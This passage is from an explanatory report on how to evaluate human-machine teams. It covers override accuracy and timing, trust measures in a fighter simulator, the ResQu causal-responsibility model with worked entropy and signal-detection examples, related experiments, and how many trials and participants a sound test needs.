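The commanders' first answers also help to explain the 76 wrong acceptances. In 36 of them, the commander's first answer was right but the commander gave it up, so a clearer warning about the drone's reliability might have helped. In the other 40, the commander and the drone were both wrong, and only better information, such as a thermal image, could have helped.

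Asking for a first answer takes time, and people may become reluctant to change an answer they have already given. In a test with a short deadline, a separate group could judge the same cases without the drone. Their average would be a fair baseline for comparing groups, but it would not show which answers a particular commander had changed.

### Timing and conflict

A correct override helps only if it arrives in time. If 6 of the commander's 24 correct overrides arrive too late and all the wrong ones arrive in time, the net loss grows from 12 right answers to 18. Evaluators therefore need to measure timing and conflict as well as correctness.

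| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses in time | Share of all requests that the person answers within the time budget | Whether the answers are right |
| Late overrides | Share of overrides that arrive after they can change the outcome | People who saw that they were too late and didn't try |
| Disagreement rate | Share of cases in which the two first judgements differ | Errors that both make |
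| Time to resolution | Time from the start of a conflict until one course of action is settled | Whether the right side prevailed |
| Repeated changes of control | Number of times control passes back and forth in one conflict | Conflicts that nobody notices |

The first measure must include people who never answer, since average response times leave them out.

Response time also has to be measured from when the problem becomes detectable. In the Uber crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator touched the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Measured from the alert, the response time would be 0.18 seconds, which looks excellent even though the response came too late to prevent the crash.

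Counting changes of control would have revealed the struggle between pilots and software on the Lion Air flight, but it would have shown nothing unusual about the Ressac helicopter, whose pilot took control once and gave it back once.

### Trust in a fighter cockpit

Evaluators can measure trust by asking people about it, watching what they do or recording their bodies' responses. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tried all three at CAE, a company that makes training simulators. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four drones against air defences from an F-16 simulator. In each of four missions, the system helped them decide whether each of five radar signals came from a real target or a decoy.

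Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet, which blinked if they had not entered a rating for 45 seconds. Ratings averaged 3.8 in missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.4 in missions with mostly bad ones. These live ratings had no significant relationship with performance, but scores on a questionnaire after each mission had a correlation of 0.41 with how accurately people classified the signals and 0.48 with how often they followed the recommendations.

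These correlations don't show that trust improved decisions, because good recommendations could have increased both trust and accuracy. They also pool several missions from each participant, so they include fewer independent observations than the number of missions suggests.

The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless connection to the wristbands that recorded physiological signals, and the researchers had usable heart data only for pilots. Heart rate differed around the moments when pilots learned whether a decision had been right. The difference was statistically significant but less than a tenth of the normal variation. Such news could also affect someone's heart rate without changing their trust.

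Behaviour is easier to record, but it reflects workload and habit as well as trust. Evaluators should at least separate *compliance*, which is how people respond to an alarm, from *reliance* in the narrower sense, which is what they do when no alarm sounds. For example, a commander may check every alert promptly but never look at the video between alerts.

### The ResQu model

The reliance table shows whether a person's interventions help, but not how much of the outcome the person determines. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of this share, called *causal responsibility*. A low share means that the person had little influence on the outcome, but it doesn't settle who is to blame or legally liable.

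The measure comes from information theory. Let *Y* be the machine's classification and *Z* what the whole system finally does. The person's share is:

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the *entropy* of the outcome, which measures its uncertainty. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability *p* times log₂(1/p). H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. In the model, this remainder counts as the person's contribution. The person's share is 0% if they always follow the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if their decisions are unrelated to the machine's.

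In the example with 60 overrides, suppose the drone labels half the shapes as swimmers and the commander overrides 6% of each label. H(Z) is then 1 bit and H(Z | Y) is 0.33 bits, so the commander's share is 33%. The share would be the same whether all 60 overrides were right or all 60 were wrong. A commander who ignored the drone and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%.

To predict the share before anyone uses a system, Douer and Meyer add *signal detection theory*. It describes each party by its *sensitivity* (how well it separates real targets from other objects) and its *threshold* (how much evidence it requires before reporting a target). Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence for targets and the average for other objects, in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, a detector with a *d′* of 1 catches 69% of targets and gives false alarms for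 31% of other objects, while one with a *d′* of 2.3 catches 87% and gives false alarms for 13%.

Their worked case is a weapon that classifies objects while an operator decides whether to engage each one. One object in five is a real target, and engaging a wrong object is two-thirds as bad as missing a target. The best threshold is then (0.8 / 0.2) × (2/3), or about 2.7. A detector working alone should report a target when the evidence is at least 2.7 times as likely to come from a target as from something else. An operator who also has the machine's answer lowers this threshold when the machine reports a target and raises it when it doesn't. The operator's share depends mainly on how the two sensitivities compare:

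| Machine's sensitivity | Operator's share |
| --- | --- |
| Less than a third of the operator's | Almost 100% |
| Equal, with both low | 60% to 80% |
| Equal, with both high | 40% to 60% |
| More than double the operator's | Less than 20% |
| More than triple the operator's | Close to 0 |

The operator makes the final decision in every row. A person with formal final authority may still contribute very little to what the system does, because a sensible person will nearly always follow a much better machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading.

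The prediction assumes that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, shares its designers' view of the costs and has independent information. The model also leaves out time. It assigns the same share to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, although an operator who doesn't respond blocks the attack when in the loop and allows it when on the loop.

Entropy reflects how often the person changes the outcome, not how much is at stake, so a person with a low share can still be indispensable. A commander who overrode one decision in 10,000 and saved a life each time would have a share of about 0.15%.

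### Students, rectangles and a dairy

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students, who played quality inspectors and judged from a rectangle's length whether a product was defective. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. The researchers controlled each student's sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped.

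| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share | Team's sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

With 40% of items defective, an ideal student would reject an item 98% of the time after a red light and 1% of the time after a green one. That leaves 0.12 of 0.98 bits of uncertainty, which gives the predicted 12%. Such a student would go against the machine in fewer than 2 of 100 cases.

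Real students went against the machine much more often, and their share was 46%. The team's sensitivity was 2.0, lower than the machine's own 2.3, so the students would have done better by following the lights. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. In a second experiment with 30 other students, the share was 43%.

The second experiment also changed the machine's threshold. With the same sensitivity, the machine caught 99.6% of defects but gave false alarms for 65% of good items. The predicted share rose from 12% to 73%, and the measured share was 85%. A person can therefore have more influence over a machine of the same ability if its designers weigh errors differently.

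Across all six conditions, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, though a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far too low. The model predicted the order of the conditions well but badly underestimated people's influence where the machine was much better than they were. That case matters most for the argument about humans in the loop. Students also had 30 seconds for each rectangle, so the experiments show little about decisions under time pressure.

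*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, 2019) applied the responsibility model to a common fault in a dairy. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a scenario based on this fault. An alert indicated that a container was empty and needed cleaning, but the shift manager had filled it with milk half an hour earlier and then left the room. The automation was so much better than the operator that the best policy was always to follow it. The operator's calculated responsibility was therefore zero. The control-room operator also thought the operator bore little responsibility, but the other staff judged the case very differently.

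An average over many events is hard to apply to a single accident, so *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds two measures for single events. One measures how much the person contributed to the information behind the decision, and the other measures how reasonable the person's action was.

### Designing a sound test

A test should compare the team with the person alone and the machine alone. Neither of Douer and Meyer's experiments had students work without the lights, so the experiments can't show directly how much the machine helped. Logs may be enough to calculate how the machine would have done alone if the outcome of one case doesn't affect the next. But if an override sends a drone somewhere else, everything it sees afterwards changes, so the machine has to be tested alone in separate runs.

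In a test, the machine has to fail about as often as it does in real use. Suppose a commander catches 80% of a drone's errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its right answers. In a test of 1,000 cases where the drone is wrong 20% of the time, the commander corrects 160 errors and introduces 80, a net gain of 80. If the drone is wrong only 1% of the time in real use, the same commander corrects 8 errors and introduces 99 over 1,000 cases, a net loss of 91. Frequent failures also keep people alert, so the commander would probably catch a smaller share of errors in real use.

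Sessions should include long quiet periods, since attention can fade within half an hour. Faults should be unexpected and include a frozen display and a lost radio link as well as a wrong classification. The person should sometimes fail too. An experimenter could tell a participant to stop responding at a certain moment, to test whether the machine detects this and how it responds.

The participants should resemble the people who will use the system, including tired, older and less experienced ones. Results should show how the weakest operators did, because an average can hide a few people who miss every failure.

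### How many trials?

Observing rare failures takes many trials. If a failure has probability *p* in each independent case, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/p. But one failure shows very little about how often people catch failures, so the last column gives the number of cases that would produce 100 failures on average.

| Failure rate | Cases for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Cases for 100 failures on average |
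| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000,000 |

If people catch 80 of 100 failures, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The range widens to about 49% to 94% if they catch 8 of 10. At ten seconds a case, 100,000 cases would take about 278 hours.

Evaluators can save time by inserting a failure into each session instead of waiting for one. But a participant who has just seen the machine fail will watch it more closely, so only the first failure is a true surprise, and each person provides only one data point. Suppose a change to the team raises the share of people who catch the failure from 60% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a test needs about 82 people in each of two groups, or 164 sessions with one failure each. A programme might use long sessions with a single failure to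 measure how people respond to a surprise, and shorter sessions with many failures to find out which kinds of failure people miss.

### Testing in practice

The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, has proposed a framework for testing human-machine teams. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) divides the measures into three groups. *Capability* covers what the team can do at the start, including what its members know about the mission. *Interaction* is how they work together, including interventions and trust. *Performance* is the result, including whether it came in time. The paper recommends assessing the person, the machine and the team for all three kinds of measure.

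Wojton and colleagues warn that mission outcomes alone don't reveal a team's vulnerabilities. A team may find every survivor even though its drone searched badly, perhaps because the medic happened to look in the right place. The reliance table and the conflict measures would help fill in the framework's interaction group, but its categories don't by themselves determine how many failures or participants a test needs.

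The 2025 fighter experiment covered parts of all three groups but fell short of a realistic test in other ways. About half the system's recommendations were wrong, no mission lasted more than 15 minutes, and nobody worked without the system. The Air Force's DASH 2 trial compared crews with and without software, but its published results do not include the crews' accuracy when using it.

Researchers also have no single agreed set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research up to 2025, found several metrics for whether people rely on AI appropriately. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee describe a US Navy workshop whose top two research priorities were better team metrics and better testbeds. They are developing a rubric for *responsivity*, a machine's ability to anticipate what its partner needs and respond usefully. One criterion is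 whether the machine notices that the person has missed a signal. They had not yet tested the rubric with people when they described it.

CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project note from a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, calls the safety assessment of autonomous systems an open research problem. It says that no existing method connects the behaviour people want from a whole system to requirements that engineers can formally verify, particularly for human-machine teams. For example, engineers might prove that a drone never drops a device without approval, but that wouldn't show that the commander will approve the right drops.
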